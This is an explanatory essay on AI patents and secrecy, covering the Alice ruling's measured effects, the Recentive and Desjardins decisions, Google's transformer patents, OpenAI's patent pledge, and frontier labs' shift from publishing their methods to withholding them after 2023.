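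Their sample contained 1,020 affected companies and 2,382 competitors, all publicly traded. They compared how more and less exposed firms changed between 2011–2013 and 2015–2017, which removes lasting differences between firms and shocks common to all of them. They counted a firm as small if its assets were below the median for its product-market rivals, so "small" does not mean a start-up. The table shows the estimated effect of a one-standard-deviation increase in exposure. Where there are two figures, patents are weighted by value in the first and by citations in the second.

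| Outcome | Small firms | Large firms |
|---|---|---|
| Patents relative to sales | −68%; −49% | −51%; −75% |
| Research spending relative to sales | +93%; +56% | No significant change |
| Venture capital for similar start-ups, relative to the firm's sales | +105%; +66% | Smaller increase |
| Operating margin, in percentage points | −30.9; −18.6 | No significant change |
| Market value relative to assets | −13.0%; −10.6% | No significant change |
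| Spending on acquisitions of firms with patents, relative to sales | No significant change | −19.2%; −23.3% |
| Share of annual report mentioning non-disclosure agreements | +45.6% | No significant change |

Small firms faced more competition from new entrants, and their rivals' products became more like their own. Large firms' sales grew slightly faster, and fewer companies sued them for infringement. Large firms also spent less on buying companies with patents, perhaps because they could now copy an idea without buying the company that owned it. The paper's abstract says that large firms' market valuations rose too, but the detailed results show no statistically significant gain.

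The effects largely disappeared when the authors randomly shuffled the exposure scores between firms, which suggests that the effects did not arise by chance. Their size is less certain. Several of the measures are ratios to sales, so a fall in a small firm's sales could make its research spending appear to rise. About 65% of the firms had almost no exposure, so the large percentages describe a heavily exposed minority. Investors seem to have expected modest losses, as even the most exposed 5% of firms lost only about 0.8% of their value, relative to the market, in the days around the ruling.

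The study's best-known estimate is that *Alice* led to at least 3,237 fewer patents a year. The study sorted patents in the 20 most affected technology areas into ten bands of risk, according to how closely they resembled rejected applications. By 2017, the share of patents in the riskiest band had fallen to 38% of its earlier level. For each of the riskier bands, the study multiplied the proportional fall by the number of patents in that band in 2013. The sum of these results is about a tenth of the 31,249 patents granted in those areas in 2013.

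The words "at least" are partly justified, since the calculation covers only 20 areas. But total grants in those areas rose slightly between 2013 and 2017, to 32,662. The estimate therefore measures a shift away from risky patents, and some of that shift may reflect better drafting. Google told the patent office in 2017 that its applications did better when they clearly described a technical solution to a technical problem, as Whalen and Zingg noted. An invention described this way might move to a safer band and be counted as a lost patent, even though its owner had obtained one.

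### Whether firms turned to secrecy

Some company lawyers had no doubt that *Alice* encouraged secrecy. In Managing IP's *Alice five years on*, a lawyer at a US insurance company said that inventions which had lost eligibility "went right to trade secret protection", and called the link almost a direct correlation. Roger Shang of Alibaba, the Chinese technology company, more cautiously called uncertainty over eligibility one possible reason among several for choosing secrecy. Lawyers at medical device makers described a similar move to secrecy, but complained that it is hard to keep a secret in a product customers can examine.

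These lawyers took part in the decisions, so their accounts are good evidence that the ruling influenced some of those decisions. But they were few, most were anonymous, and none said how many inventions their company had kept secret. The software industry was also divided over the ruling. Chris Mohr of the Software and Information Industry Association, a trade body, told Managing IP that it had been a great benefit because it let companies dispose of bad patent lawsuits early. Google, Amazon and Microsoft had all filed briefs supporting CLS Bank, according to Acikalin and colleagues, so they evidently did not expect to lose much if Alice lost.

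The only causal evidence here is the 45.6% rise in mentions of non-disclosure agreements among exposed small firms. The abstract of an earlier draft, *Intellectual Property Protection Lost and Competition* (Acikalin, Caskurlu and colleagues, 2022), said that these firms had employees sign more of the agreements, but the study counted paragraphs in annual reports that mentioned them. Exposed small firms also wrote more about risks to their intellectual property, so some may have begun to describe agreements that their staff had been signing for years. The study found no significant increase in mentions of non-compete agreements, which restrict where employees can work after they leave.

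Better evidence would be hard to collect, because nobody outside a company can count the methods it has kept secret. Even if the result is correct, we can infer little from it about frontier labs, the companies that train the most capable AI models of their day. Large firms showed no significant change, the sample did not include privately held companies such as OpenAI, and the data stop in 2017.

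The timing also counts against *Alice* as the main reason for secrecy in AI. Leading AI firms kept publishing important methods for years after the ruling and began to withhold them in 2023, four years after the patent office had made eligibility easier to establish. Managers in other industries had rated secrecy above patents for protecting processes since the 1980s. *Alice* may still have made patents a less attractive alternative once AI firms had other reasons to stop publishing.

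### Recentive, Desjardins and the current rules

The Federal Circuit first ruled directly on the eligibility of machine learning patents in April 2025, in *Recentive v. Fox*. Recentive Analytics had patented the use of machine learning to schedule live events and create network maps, which determine what each local television station broadcasts. It sued the broadcaster Fox in Delaware, where the trial judge held the patents ineligible, and the Federal Circuit agreed. According to Manatt's *Machine Learning AI Invention for Optimizing TV Scheduling*, the court limited its ruling to patents that apply "generic machine learning to new data environments" without disclosing any improvement to the models.

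Recentive objected that the court had confused eligibility with the separate question of whether an invention is new and non-obvious, according to Fed Circuit Blog's *Recentive Analytics, Inc. v. Fox Corp*. This is a fair complaint about the test, because a judge is more likely to call a technique generic if it is familiar. But the Federal Circuit refused to rehear the case in July 2025, and the Supreme Court declined to take it that December. One patent lawyer told Law360 that the ruling was "just sort of a speed bump", while another worried that lower courts would read it too broadly.

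A frontier lab's main training methods would usually fall outside this ruling, because they improve the model itself. The patent office considered a method of that kind in *Ex parte Desjardins*, which concerned an application by Google DeepMind. The method tackles catastrophic forgetting, the tendency of a neural network to lose an old skill when it learns a new one. In simplified form, training minimises

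error on the new task + λ × sum over all parameters of importance × (new value − old value)².

The parameters are the model's internal numbers, and importance measures how much each one matters to the old task. The constant λ sets how strongly the computer protects the old skill. When λ is 1, changing a parameter by 0.1 adds 0.1 to the total if its importance is 10, but only 0.001 if its importance is 0.1. The computer therefore learns the new task mainly by adjusting parameters that matter little to the old one. One model can then handle several tasks, which saves storage.

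A patent examiner had rejected DeepMind's claims as obvious. When DeepMind appealed, the patent office's appeal board added a second objection, that the claims covered an abstract mathematical calculation. DeepMind replied that its method reduced storage and prevented forgetting, but the board was not persuaded, according to the law firm Norton Rose Fulbright. In September 2025, John Squires intervened eight days after being confirmed as the office's director. He acted without a request from DeepMind and called the board's eligibility ruling "troubling", according to Cooley's *Ex Parte Desjardins* (2025).

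Squires and two colleagues accepted that DeepMind's claims involved mathematics but held that they were eligible for a patent because, as a whole, they improved how the model worked. In November 2025 the USPTO made the decision a binding precedent for its examiners and appeal board. DeepMind still had no patent, because its claims remained rejected as obvious.

In December 2025 the patent office told examiners how to apply the decision. *Advance notice of change to the MPEP* (Kim, 2025) added DeepMind's method to the examiners' manual as an example of an improvement in computing. An application must explain the improvement in enough detail for a specialist to recognise it, and the claim must include the steps that produce it. Examiners must not dismiss those steps by describing the invention too generally. Kim presented these instructions as consistent with existing guidance, but they make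 a rejection like the one DeepMind received much harder to justify.

*Desjardins* is consistent with *Recentive* because it concerned a better way to train a model, while *Recentive* concerned a new use for existing models. But *Desjardins* is less secure, because the Federal Circuit has said that it is not bound by the patent office's guidance, as Lemley and Zyontz pointed out. A court could still invalidate a patent that the office had granted under the new rules. *Desjardins* also does not help a patent owner discover what training method a rival is using.

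### Reform bills and European practice

Congress could replace the *Alice* test but has struggled to agree on how. The Senate held hearings in 2019, and in 2023 Senators Thom Tillis and Chris Coons introduced the Patent Eligibility Restoration Act. It would have replaced the exceptions that courts have created with a short list, which includes mathematical formulas that are not part of a useful invention. Coons argued that existing law discouraged innovation in AI and other fields. The bill did not pass, and its sponsors introduced a new version in 2025. Whalen and Zingg thought the debate had exaggerated the uncertainty *Alice* caused for AI, but they accepted that legislation would give applicants more warning than a court ruling.

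The European Patent Office applies its strictest test to obviousness rather than eligibility. The European Patent Convention excludes mathematical methods and computer programs only "as such", and a claim can usually avoid that exclusion by specifying a computer. But when examiners assess obviousness, they count only the features that help to solve a technical problem. Under the office's guidelines, a neural network used in a heart monitor to detect irregular heartbeats serves a technical purpose, but one that sorts documents purely by their wording does not. In 2022 one of the office's appeal boards rejected a Mitsubishi Electric application for a neural network with fewer connections. The design saved storage, but the claim did not tie the network to any technical task. After *Desjardins*, a general-purpose training method may be easier to patent in the United States than in Europe, although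 some US commentators have suggested that AI inventors would do better in Europe.

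## Google's transformer: published, patented and used without payment

Google published the transformer, the design behind most large language models, in June 2017, three weeks after applying for a patent on it. OpenAI and other rivals built businesses on the design, and Google is not known to have charged any of them for using it. From about 2012 to 2022, AI firms published many of their most important methods and often patented them too.

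### How the transformer works

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and represents each one as a list of numbers. Earlier networks usually processed the tokens one after another, so each step could begin only after the previous one had finished. *Attention Is All You Need* (2017), a paper by eight researchers, introduced the transformer, which can process all the tokens of a training text at once and therefore trains much faster. It relies on self-attention, a calculation of how much each token should draw on the others.

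The network computes three lists of numbers for every token: a query, a key and a value. To update one token, it compares that token's query with the key of each token in the text, which gives a score for each. It then converts the scores into weights:

weight on a token = exp(its score) ÷ sum of exp(score) over all tokens,

where exp(x) is e raised to the power x. The updated token is the sum of all the values, each multiplied by its weight.

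Google Research's *Transformer* illustrates this with a sentence in which "it" could refer to an animal or a street. A French translator has to know which, because the French words for "animal" and "street" have different genders. If the query for "it" scores 3 against "animal", 1 against "street" and 0 against "it", and the other words are ignored, the weights are about 84%, 11% and 4%. The updated "it" therefore draws mainly on "animal".

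The original transformer has an encoder, which reads the sentence to be translated, and a decoder, which writes the translation one token at a time. OpenAI's GPT models use only the decoder, as Cravath's *How ChatGPT Understands Context* (2024) notes. They treat the user's prompt and the answer as one continuous text and keep predicting the next token.

### Whether the patents cover GPT

Unlike the inventors of RSA encryption, Google applied for a patent before it published. On 23 May 2017 it filed a provisional application, which reserves a filing date, and the paper appeared on 12 June. Google filed a full application in May 2018, so the resulting US patents can last until May 2038.

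| US patents | First filed | Granted | What the main claim requires |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,452,978 | May 2017 | October 2019 | An encoder and a decoder |
| 10,719,764 | May 2017 | July 2020 | A decoder with self-attention |
| 11,556,786 and two later patents | October 2017 | January 2023 to July 2025 | In the original application, a decoder that continues a combined text |

People often say that GPT models don't infringe Google's patent because they have no encoder. This is probably true of the first patent, which Rapacke Law Group's *What Founders Must Know* describes as requiring a specific encoder-decoder design.

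The second patent, Shazeer, Gomez and colleagues' *Attention-Based Sequence Transduction Neural Networks* (2020), is broader. Its main claim covers a decoder that receives a representation of the input and applies self-attention to the output so far, using queries, keys and values. Only narrower claims mention the encoder's output. A GPT model could well infringe the main claim as worded. OpenAI could answer that the patent describes a system with both an encoder and a decoder, and that a court should either limit the claim to such a system or hold that Google claimed more than it had described. No court has had to decide the question.

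Google's third set of patents is aimed squarely at decoder-only models. It first filed for them in October 2017, eight months before OpenAI released the first GPT. The main claim in the application, Shazeer, Kaiser and colleagues' *Attention-Based Decoder-Only Sequence Transduction Neural Networks* (2020), repeats these steps:

1. Join the input to the tokens generated so far.
2. Pass the combined text through a decoder with masked self-attention, which stops the model from looking ahead.
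3. Give every possible next token a score.
4. Use the scores to select one, and add it to the output.

This fairly describes how ChatGPT writes an answer. Trea's *Ryan Sepassi*, a list of one inventor's patents, shows that the first two patents on this design were issued in January 2023 and January 2024. Patent Leaderboard's *Ryan Sepassi* adds a third, from July 2025. Applicants often narrow their claims to satisfy an examiner, so the granted patents may cover less than the application did. But they may still cover ChatGPT's method, so it isn't safe to assume that Google patented the wrong version and left OpenAI free to use the transformer.

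### Why Google published its method

*Who owns artificial intelligence?*, a working paper by Calvin and Leung (2020) at Oxford's Centre for the Governance of AI, examined why companies were building up AI patents while giving away their research. Recruitment was one reason for the openness. Leading researchers wanted to present their work at conferences, and Apple's secrecy made it harder to hire them. Apple responded in 2017 by launching a machine learning journal and letting its staff publish at the main conferences.

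Publishing also brought in customers. Google gave away TensorFlow, its software for building AI models, hoping that developers would rent Google's computers to run their models. This business, cloud computing, earned Amazon $25 billion in 2018, Microsoft $23 billion and Google $4 billion.

A firm that published could also expect to benefit from other people's improvements. The transformer depended on earlier open research. Google's patent cites the 2014 paper that introduced attention for translation and a 2016 paper on layer normalisation, which keeps the numbers inside a network within a stable range. Academic researchers led both papers. OpenAI later published work on training models from human feedback and on how performance improves with scale, and Google could use that freely too.

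In 2017, publishing seemed to carry little risk for Google. The transformer paper tested the design on translation, which Google offered free, and Google made most of its money from advertising. OpenAI was a non-profit with no commercial product. Google gave away its whole lead on the transformer, but it had little reason to expect that a reader would use the design to build a rival to its search engine.

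### Why Google patented it as well

Google's stated reason for patenting was defensive. A company sued over one technology can countersue over another, which gives both sides a reason to settle. Calvin and Leung report that Suzanne Michel, a Google patent lawyer, described this in 2013 as "mutually assured destruction". Google had been short of patents during the legal battles over smartphones in 2011, when it agreed to pay about $12 billion for Motorola. Analysts thought it mainly wanted Motorola's patents.

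Maintaining a large patent collection is cheap by comparison. At the rates Calvin and Leung list, a big company pays $12,600 in maintenance fees over the life of a US patent. For the roughly 50,000 patents they attribute to Google, that is $630 million over 20 years, or about $30 million a year.

Publishing the paper was enough to stop others from patenting the transformer, because nobody can patent what is already public, but Google needed a patent if it wanted something to countersue with. Google researchers sometimes used the cheaper method of publishing a disclosure. *Sequence Transduction Neural Networks With Localized Self-Attention* (Ding and Soricut, 2019), for example, describes a variant of the transformer and appeared in an online archive of technical disclosures.

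Spokespeople for Google and DeepMind said in 2018 that the companies "hold patents defensively, not with the intent to start fights with others". Consistent with that, there is no public record of Google suing or demanding a fee over the transformer, or over its 2016 patent on dropout. Private agreements are harder to rule out. In 2018, for example, Google and the Chinese company Tencent agreed to share patents, and such a deal can cover AI methods without mentioning them.

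However, a stated intention does not bind a company. Google's *Patents in the Service of Open Source* sets out a more formal promise not to assert patents against open-source software, but that promise would not protect a closed commercial service such as ChatGPT. Other firms avoided making any promise. When a journalist asked Facebook about its AI patents, the company said only that the patents did not indicate its current or future plans.

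### What enforcement would have involved

A rival's use of the transformer was fairly easy to detect, although methods that run on a rival's servers are usually hard to detect. GPT stands for "generative pre-trained transformer", and OpenAI described the architecture of its early models in published papers. Anyone can also download an open-weight model, whose maker has released the learned numbers, and see how its layers fit together. Dropout would be harder to detect, because it operates only during training and the finished model may show no sign of it.

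Later designs can also fall outside a claim. One of the narrower claims in Google's second patent covers only networks that combine each token with a code for its position in the text. Many newer models record position by rotating the queries and keys instead, so they would probably avoid that claim, but they would not avoid the main claim, which has no requirement about position.

But a claim that broad is vulnerable to earlier work, as Karmarkar's was. Researchers had used forms of self-attention before Google did. The patent's references include a February 2017 paper on a language model that applied attention to its own recent words, using separate keys and values. OpenAI could argue that Google's main claim describes little more than this. Google could reply that the examiner considered the paper and still allowed the claim.

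A defendant could also challenge the patents as abstract ideas under *Alice*. Google would have a reasonable answer, since the transformer speeds up training and so improves the model itself, but AI patents in general do face this risk. In May 2026, a federal court in California dismissed a suit against OpenAI over text-to-video patents because the patents failed the *Alice* test, according to Bloomberg Law's *Case* (2026).

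The risk of a countersuit was probably what deterred Google most. Google sells phones, advertising, cloud computing and much else, and a competitor with patents in any of those fields could have retaliated. Microsoft, OpenAI's main investor, held more US machine learning patents than any other company in the period to 2015. Winning a case against OpenAI might have brought Google some licence fees, but patent litigation with Microsoft could have cost it far more.

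Companies with fewer products to defend have been more willing to sue. Akin's *Generative AI Companies Face Off in Patent Infringement Suit* (2023) reports that FriendliAI, a start-up, sued Hugging Face in July 2023 over a method of handling many users' requests to a transformer at once. Hugging Face had made the disputed software public, so FriendliAI could examine how it worked.

More suits followed in 2026. *OpenAI Sued Over AI Patents Covering Retrieval, Personalization and Content Generation* (IPWatchdog, 2026) reports that Many Worlds, a patent owner, sued OpenAI in August over five patents. The complaint relies heavily on features that OpenAI itself documents, such as settings for how closely a search result must match a query. Law360's *Anthropic Accused Of Infringing AI Attention Patents* reports that a Texas company sued Anthropic in November over patents on attention. *Flinn AI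 Technologies has sued OpenAI and Anthropic* (Hetzscholdt, 2026) identifies the company as Flinn and dates its patent applications to 2015 and 2016, before the transformer. In December, *Should we expect a wave of AI patent cases?* (Robert, 2026) reported that MIT had filed its third patent suit against a cloud company since May.

These cases are too recent to show whether the patents will hold up in court. But the plaintiffs evidently think AI patents are worth enforcing, and they have found ways to allege infringement without access to the defendant's servers. Google could have brought a similar case over the transformer, perhaps a stronger one. It seems more likely that Google held back for business reasons than because its patents were unenforceable.

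### OpenAI's patents and its pledge

OpenAI began filing patents in mid-2022, a few months before it launched ChatGPT, despite its reputation for relying on secrecy. IPKat's *OpenAI's large language model (LLM) patents* (2024) found that by August 2024 OpenAI had nine US patents, some granted within nine or ten months of filing, though patents often take several years. IPKat inferred that OpenAI wanted to be able to enforce them, but a company that expects to be sued also needs granted patents quickly to countersue.

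The claim IPKat quotes is narrower than it first appears, although IPKat called the claims remarkably broad. It covers generating and editing text with a language model, starting from an empty prompt. The user must give instructions and then new ones, and the developer must later train the model further using the output. A rival could offer the same editing tool without that further training, and OpenAI would have trouble finding out if the rival did include it.

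PatentVest's *What Is OpenAI Actually Patenting?* (2026) counted 69 patent families (groups of filings on one invention) belonging to OpenAI in July 2026. OpenAI had filed 49 itself and acquired the other 20 with two start-ups, Rain and Rockset. Because OpenAI sometimes filed several versions of the same idea, PatentVest estimated that there were about 35 distinct inventions. Most concern visible products, and OpenAI often filed around the time of a launch. It filed for patents on its video generator, Sora, the day before announcing it. Anthropic has about 17 families, but it bought nearly all of them.

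OpenAI has patented some training techniques, although PatentVest concluded that it had no patents on model architecture, on the recipe for a model's main training or on making models behave well. PatentVest's own table has a category for training, scaling and safety, and at least one OpenAI patent describes a training method in some detail. Developers first train a small model on video of computer use that people have labelled with the matching clicks and keystrokes. That model then labels a much larger collection of internet video, which the developers use to train a second model to operate a computer. OpenAI may have applied for other training patents that are not yet public, but nothing published so far discloses how it trains its main models.

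OpenAI promised in October 2024 to use its patents only defensively. The promise, set out in *Our approach to patents* (2025), excludes anyone who threatens or brings a claim against the company, helps someone else do so, or engages in "activities that harm us or our users". A competitor arguably harms OpenAI just by taking its customers. MBHB's *OpenAI’s patent licensing “promise” is not what it seems* (2024) criticised the breadth of these exceptions, and Crouch (2024), in *The Substance of OpenAI’s Patent Pledge?*, thought the pledge might prove to be mainly public relations. *OpenAI’s patent pledge*, a scholarly analysis, adds that the pledge does not make clear how long it lasts, so other firms take a risk by relying on it.

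Lawyers quoted in Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Patent Pledge Hints at Broader Infringement Suit Strategy* (2024) thought OpenAI might be preparing for lawsuits, including some from patent trolls. OpenAI's patents would do little against trolls, which make no products that could infringe them, but would be more useful against Google or Microsoft.

AI firms therefore did not simply replace patents with secrecy. Google kept adding to its transformer patents, filing another application in January 2024 (Shazeer, Gomez and colleagues, 2024), and OpenAI went from no patents to dozens. The larger change was in what firms published. Google's paper made the transformer public 17 months before the patent office published the original application, so the application revealed almost nothing new. In 2023 the leading labs began to withhold their main methods, and applying to patent those methods would disclose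 them.

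## OpenAI and Google DeepMind stop publishing their main methods

OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023 with a long technical report that left out how the company had built the model. A month earlier, Google had told its researchers to hold back papers until it had turned their findings into products, and its AI lab Google DeepMind later tightened the rules. People at both firms cited competition, and OpenAI also cited safety. Their stated reasons had little to do with patent law.

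### What OpenAI disclosed about GPT-3 and GPT-4

*Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann et al., 2020) describes GPT-3 in enough detail for a well-funded rival to attempt a copy. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) contains far less detail about GPT-4.

| Item | GPT-3 (May 2020) | GPT-4 (March 2023) |
|---|---|---|
| Number of parameters | 175 billion | Withheld |
| Architecture | Transformer with 96 layers, each 12,288 units wide | "Transformer-style" |
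| Training data | Five collections, with the size and weight of each | Public data, such as internet text, and licensed data |
| Amount of training text | 300 billion tokens | Withheld |
| Training settings | Batch size and learning rate | Withheld |
| Hardware | Nvidia V100 chips in a Microsoft cluster | Withheld |
| Training compute | Total given | Shown only relative to smaller models |
| Test results | Detailed | Detailed |

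The most useful part of the GPT-3 paper was probably its account of the training data. OpenAI started with Common Crawl, a public copy of much of the web. It kept the pages that most resembled good reference texts and removed near-duplicates, reducing 45 terabytes of text to 570 gigabytes. It then added selected web pages, books and Wikipedia. The filtered Common Crawl text made up about 82% of the available tokens but only 60% of the training mix, because OpenAI chose to use the better sources more often. Training went through Wikipedia more than three times and used less than half of the filtered Common Crawl text.

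In 2020, OpenAI identified two of the book collections in GPT-3's training data only as "Books1" and "Books2", and it sold access to the model without releasing its weights. But outsiders could still estimate how much computation they would need to train a copy. By a common rule of thumb, training takes six arithmetic operations per parameter per token, so GPT-3, with 175 billion parameters and 300 billion training tokens, needed about 3.15 × 10²³ operations. OpenAI's report on GPT-4 omits the parameter and token counts needed for the same estimate.

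The report does describe one technical achievement, which is that OpenAI predicted GPT-4's performance before it had finished training. Its engineers trained much smaller models by the same method and fitted a curve to the results:

L = a × Cᵇ + c.

In the formula L = aC^b + c, L is the loss, a measure of how badly the model predicts the next token, and C is the training compute as a fraction of the full-sized model's. Suppose a is 0.4, b is −0.1 and c is 1. A model trained with a ten-thousandth of the compute would have a loss of about 2.0, one trained with a thousandth would have a loss of about 1.8, and the full-sized model should reach 1.4. A firm that can predict this is much less likely to waste money on a failed training run. OpenAI published the form of the curve, which was already known, but not the values of a, b and c or the engineering that let it predict the large model's loss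 so well from small ones. Its charts also give compute as a fraction of GPT-4's, so they do not show how much GPT-4 used.

### Competition first, safety second

In its report, OpenAI attributes the omissions to "the competitive landscape and the safety implications of large-scale models". Vincent's *OpenAI co-founder on company’s past approach to openly sharing research* quotes Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, as saying that safety was "not yet as salient a reason as the competitive side". Sutskever said that almost the whole company had worked on GPT-4 for a long time and that many other companies wanted to build the same thing.

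Sutskever gave much the same answer to Kahn (2023), an editor at the business magazine Fortune. He said that OpenAI did not want commercial rivals to replicate its work quickly, and that limiting information for safety would matter later, once models could easily do serious harm.

OpenAI's founders had promised in 2015 to "freely collaborate" with others in the field. When Vincent asked what had changed, Sutskever replied, "We were wrong. Flat out, we were wrong." His explanation was about open-sourcing extremely powerful AI, which is different from publishing a parameter count. A month later, in Stanford eCorner's *Open-Source vs. Closed-Source AI* (2023), Sutskever accepted that open models keep power from concentrating in the companies that build them. He thought open-sourcing powerful future models would be irresponsible, but conceded that current models' capability was "not that high".

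Some critics suspected a third motive, fear of lawsuits. Artists and the photo agency Getty Images were already suing the makers of AI image generators over copyright, and a list of GPT-4's training data could have invited similar claims. Sutskever told Vincent that training data is technology and that OpenAI withheld it for the same reason it withheld the number of parameters. He did not reply when asked whether the data included pirated material. Fear of lawsuits could explain why OpenAI hid the data, but not why it also hid the model's size and the chips it used.

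### GPT-2 and the case for secrecy on safety grounds

OpenAI had held back a model on safety grounds once before, when it had much less to sell. In February 2019 it announced GPT-2, a model with 1.5 billion parameters, but released only a version with 124 million. It worried that people would use the larger versions to write fake news, impersonate others in email or automate abuse on social media. It released larger versions in May and August, and the full model in November.

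*Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019) reported that OpenAI staff had watched online forums during the delay and found some talk of misusing GPT-2 but no sign that anyone had made much progress. Most of the people discussing it seemed to lack the skill, and OpenAI thought press coverage of its own warning had prompted much of the talk. The report acknowledged that governments and sophisticated criminals would be harder to observe. According to *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023), the staged release divided researchers, though some still recommend the approach.

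This history makes it harder to dismiss OpenAI's concern for safety as an excuse invented for GPT-4. But OpenAI withheld different things in the two cases. In 2019 it described GPT-2's method and delayed releasing the weights. Before the weights came out, students at Brown University trained and published a similar model, partly to show that they could, and a student in Munich built a replica but decided against releasing it. Solaiman and colleagues concluded that obscurity could no longer protect GPT-2, because determined people could reproduce it from OpenAI's description.

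Because two students could afford to copy GPT-2, one might well conclude that the next dangerous model needed a secret method as well as secret weights. This argument is weaker for GPT-4, because training it reportedly cost about $63 million in computing alone. A spammer who learned how many layers the model had still could not have afforded to train a copy. The organisations that could have used the details were mainly large technology companies and governments. Helping more companies to build powerful models quickly could itself be dangerous, so there is still a safety case for secrecy, but it would lead to much the same policy as a wish to stay ahead of those companies.

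Patel and Wong (2023), in *GPT-4 Architecture, Infrastructure, Training Dataset, Costs, Vision, MoE*, rejected the safety explanation and argued that OpenAI hid the design because "what they've built is replicable". OpenAI did not conceal this commercial motive, since its chief scientist openly put competition first among its reasons. Jess Whittlestone, who worked on AI policy at a British think tank, told Vincent that OpenAI had good reasons for caution but that individual companies shouldn't be making these decisions alone.

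### How GPT-4's design leaked

Within four months, most of the basic figures that OpenAI had withheld were circulating online. In June 2023 George Hotz, the founder of a self-driving technology company, said that GPT-4 was a mixture of experts with eight parts of 220 billion parameters each. In a mixture of experts, a small network routes each token to only a few of the model's specialised parts, called experts, so a company can build a very large model without running all of it for every token.

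The Decoder's *GPT-4 architecture, datasets, costs and more leaked* (2023) reports that Soumith Chintala, a founder of the AI software project PyTorch, responded that he "might have heard the same" and that "info like this is passed around". If so, some of OpenAI's competitors may have known GPT-4's design before the public did.

Patel and Wong published a fuller account in July, with the details behind a paywall. Copies were on Twitter and the text-sharing site Pastebin by the next day. According to The Decoder's summary of the details, GPT-4 had about 1.8 trillion parameters in 120 layers, with 16 experts of about 111 billion parameters each, two of which handled each token. OpenAI had trained it on about 13 trillion tokens.

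The two leaks give nearly the same size for the model but different structures. One describes eight experts of 220 billion parameters each, or 1.76 trillion in total, and the other describes 16 of 111 billion, or 1.78 trillion. The totals may be close because both are right, or because both leaks go back to one source. More support came in March 2024, when Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, referred in a speech to a "GPT-MoE" with 1.8 trillion parameters. Many people took this to be GPT-4, according to Windows Report's *The 1.8T (trillion) parameters GPT-MoE might be GPT-4* (2024). Nvidia makes the chips that OpenAI used and was in a position to know, but it did not say that the model was GPT-4.

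The leaked figures are also consistent with each other. Two experts contain 222 billion parameters, so the rule of thumb gives 6 × 222 billion × 13 trillion, or about 1.7 × 10²⁵ operations, not counting the parts of the network that every token uses. The research group Epoch AI estimates 2.1 × 10²⁵ from the hardware and the length of training, and marks the figure as low-precision. OpenAI never disclosed its hardware either, so this estimate may rest partly on the same leaks. The total size is probably about right, but the number of experts is less certain. OpenAI has not confirmed any of these figures.

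Rivals learned less from the leaks than one might expect from the numbers. The mixture of experts was almost 30 years old, and Google had already published a language model based on it, the Switch Transformer. The leaks added evidence that the design worked at a much larger scale, but they did not include OpenAI's code, its filtered data or its method of using small models to predict the results of larger ones.

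Patel and Wong expected Google, Meta, Anthropic and several Chinese companies to match GPT-4 soon. Google announced Gemini Ultra in December 2023, and Anthropic released Claude 3 Opus in March 2024. Both companies reported scores at or above GPT-4's on many standard tests, so OpenAI's lead over its closest rivals lasted about nine to twelve months from GPT-4's release. OpenAI had used its methods for longer than that because, according to Kahn, it spent about six months refining GPT-4 after the main training and before releasing it.

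None of this shows that the rivals had found OpenAI's methods. Epoch AI estimates that Google used more than twice as much compute for Gemini Ultra as OpenAI had for GPT-4, so Google may have made up for a less efficient method by using more of it. Compute soon became much less of an obstacle. By December 2025 the largest data centre could have trained more than 20 models on GPT-4's scale every month, according to *Today’s largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs each month* (Lee, 2025).

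### Google puts products before papers

In February 2023, Jeff Dean, who had led Google's AI research for years, told a staff meeting that researchers would share their papers only after Google had turned the work into products. Dean had previously run the department rather like a university, and it had published nearly 500 studies since 2019. The Washington Post reported the announcement that May, citing two people with knowledge of the meeting, and Slashdot's *Google Shared AI Knowledge With the World* reproduces part of the report.

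Dean's reason was that OpenAI had kept up with Google by reading its papers. ChatGPT, built on the transformer that Google had published in 2017, had come out three months before the meeting and suddenly looked like a threat to Google's search business. The transformer was already public, but withholding new papers could keep competitors from using Google's next discovery.

The new rule allowed Google to publish a discovery only after making a product from it. This gave Google exclusive use of the discovery while it built the product, and for as long as a rival needed to catch up after reading the paper. Levin's research managers had valued this lead time above patents. If Google never made a product from a discovery, it could stay hidden indefinitely.

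In April 2023 Google merged its Brain research team with DeepMind, the London lab it had bought in 2014. Alba and Love (2023) described the merger as Google's latest attempt to avoid falling behind in AI. DeepMind's chief executive, Demis Hassabis, took charge of the combined lab, Google DeepMind, which later developed the Gemini models.

### DeepMind's six-month embargo

Two years later, on 1 April 2025, the Financial Times reported that Google DeepMind had made it considerably harder to publish research. Its sources were seven current and former research scientists, according to The Next Web's *DeepMind’s new research restrictions threaten AI innovation, warns Iris.ai CEO* (2025). The company delayed generative AI papers it considered "strategic" by six months, and researchers needed several approvals to publish. Xataka On's *A Google Innovation Was Crucial for the GPT Models* quotes one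 current researcher from the report as saying, "I cannot imagine us putting out the Transformer paper for general use now."

Google DeepMind stopped some papers altogether. ITdaily's *Gemini Above All* lists papers with sensitive information about Gemini and comparisons that made it look bad. It also mentions papers on weaknesses in other companies' models, which managers feared would seem hostile. Sherwood News' *Google's DeepMind is withholding AI research for competitive advantage* names OpenAI as one of those companies.

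Only the first of these categories has much to do with trade secrecy. A competitor could use a description of how Google trains Gemini, but would learn little about building a better model from a test that Gemini failed. Blocking a paper about such a test protects Google's reputation. Blocking a paper on a flaw in a rival's model spares the rival some embarrassment and makes retaliation against Google less likely.

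DeepMind replied that it still publishes hundreds of papers a year, according to TipRanks' *Google's DeepMind Tightens AI Research Release amid AI Competition*. That is compatible with what the scientists said, since the number of papers is little indication of whether the most valuable ones are among them. Daniel Zhang of Stanford's AI institute had noticed the same pattern across the industry a year earlier. He told Albergotti (2024), in *Tech companies go dark about AI advances. That's a problem for innovation*, that big companies still published many papers but were less likely to reveal how their most advanced models worked.

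ITdaily reports that DeepMind acknowledged a change of policy, so the main point of the Financial Times report is in little doubt. The scientists' accounts of particular blocked papers are harder to check, and nobody outside the company knows how many papers were blocked. Anita Schjøll Abildgaard, who runs the Norwegian start-up Iris.ai, feared that the rules would prevent releases like AlphaFold, DeepMind's system for predicting protein shapes. That may be too pessimistic, because the embargo applied to strategic work on generative AI, and publishing a protein model would reveal little about Gemini.

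A six-month embargo is also shorter than the 18 months for which the US patent office normally keeps an application confidential. DeepMind could apply for a patent on a method, wait out the embargo and still publish a year before the patent office did. The embargo gives Google a head start, and Google has to choose between patents and secrecy only for the papers it never releases.

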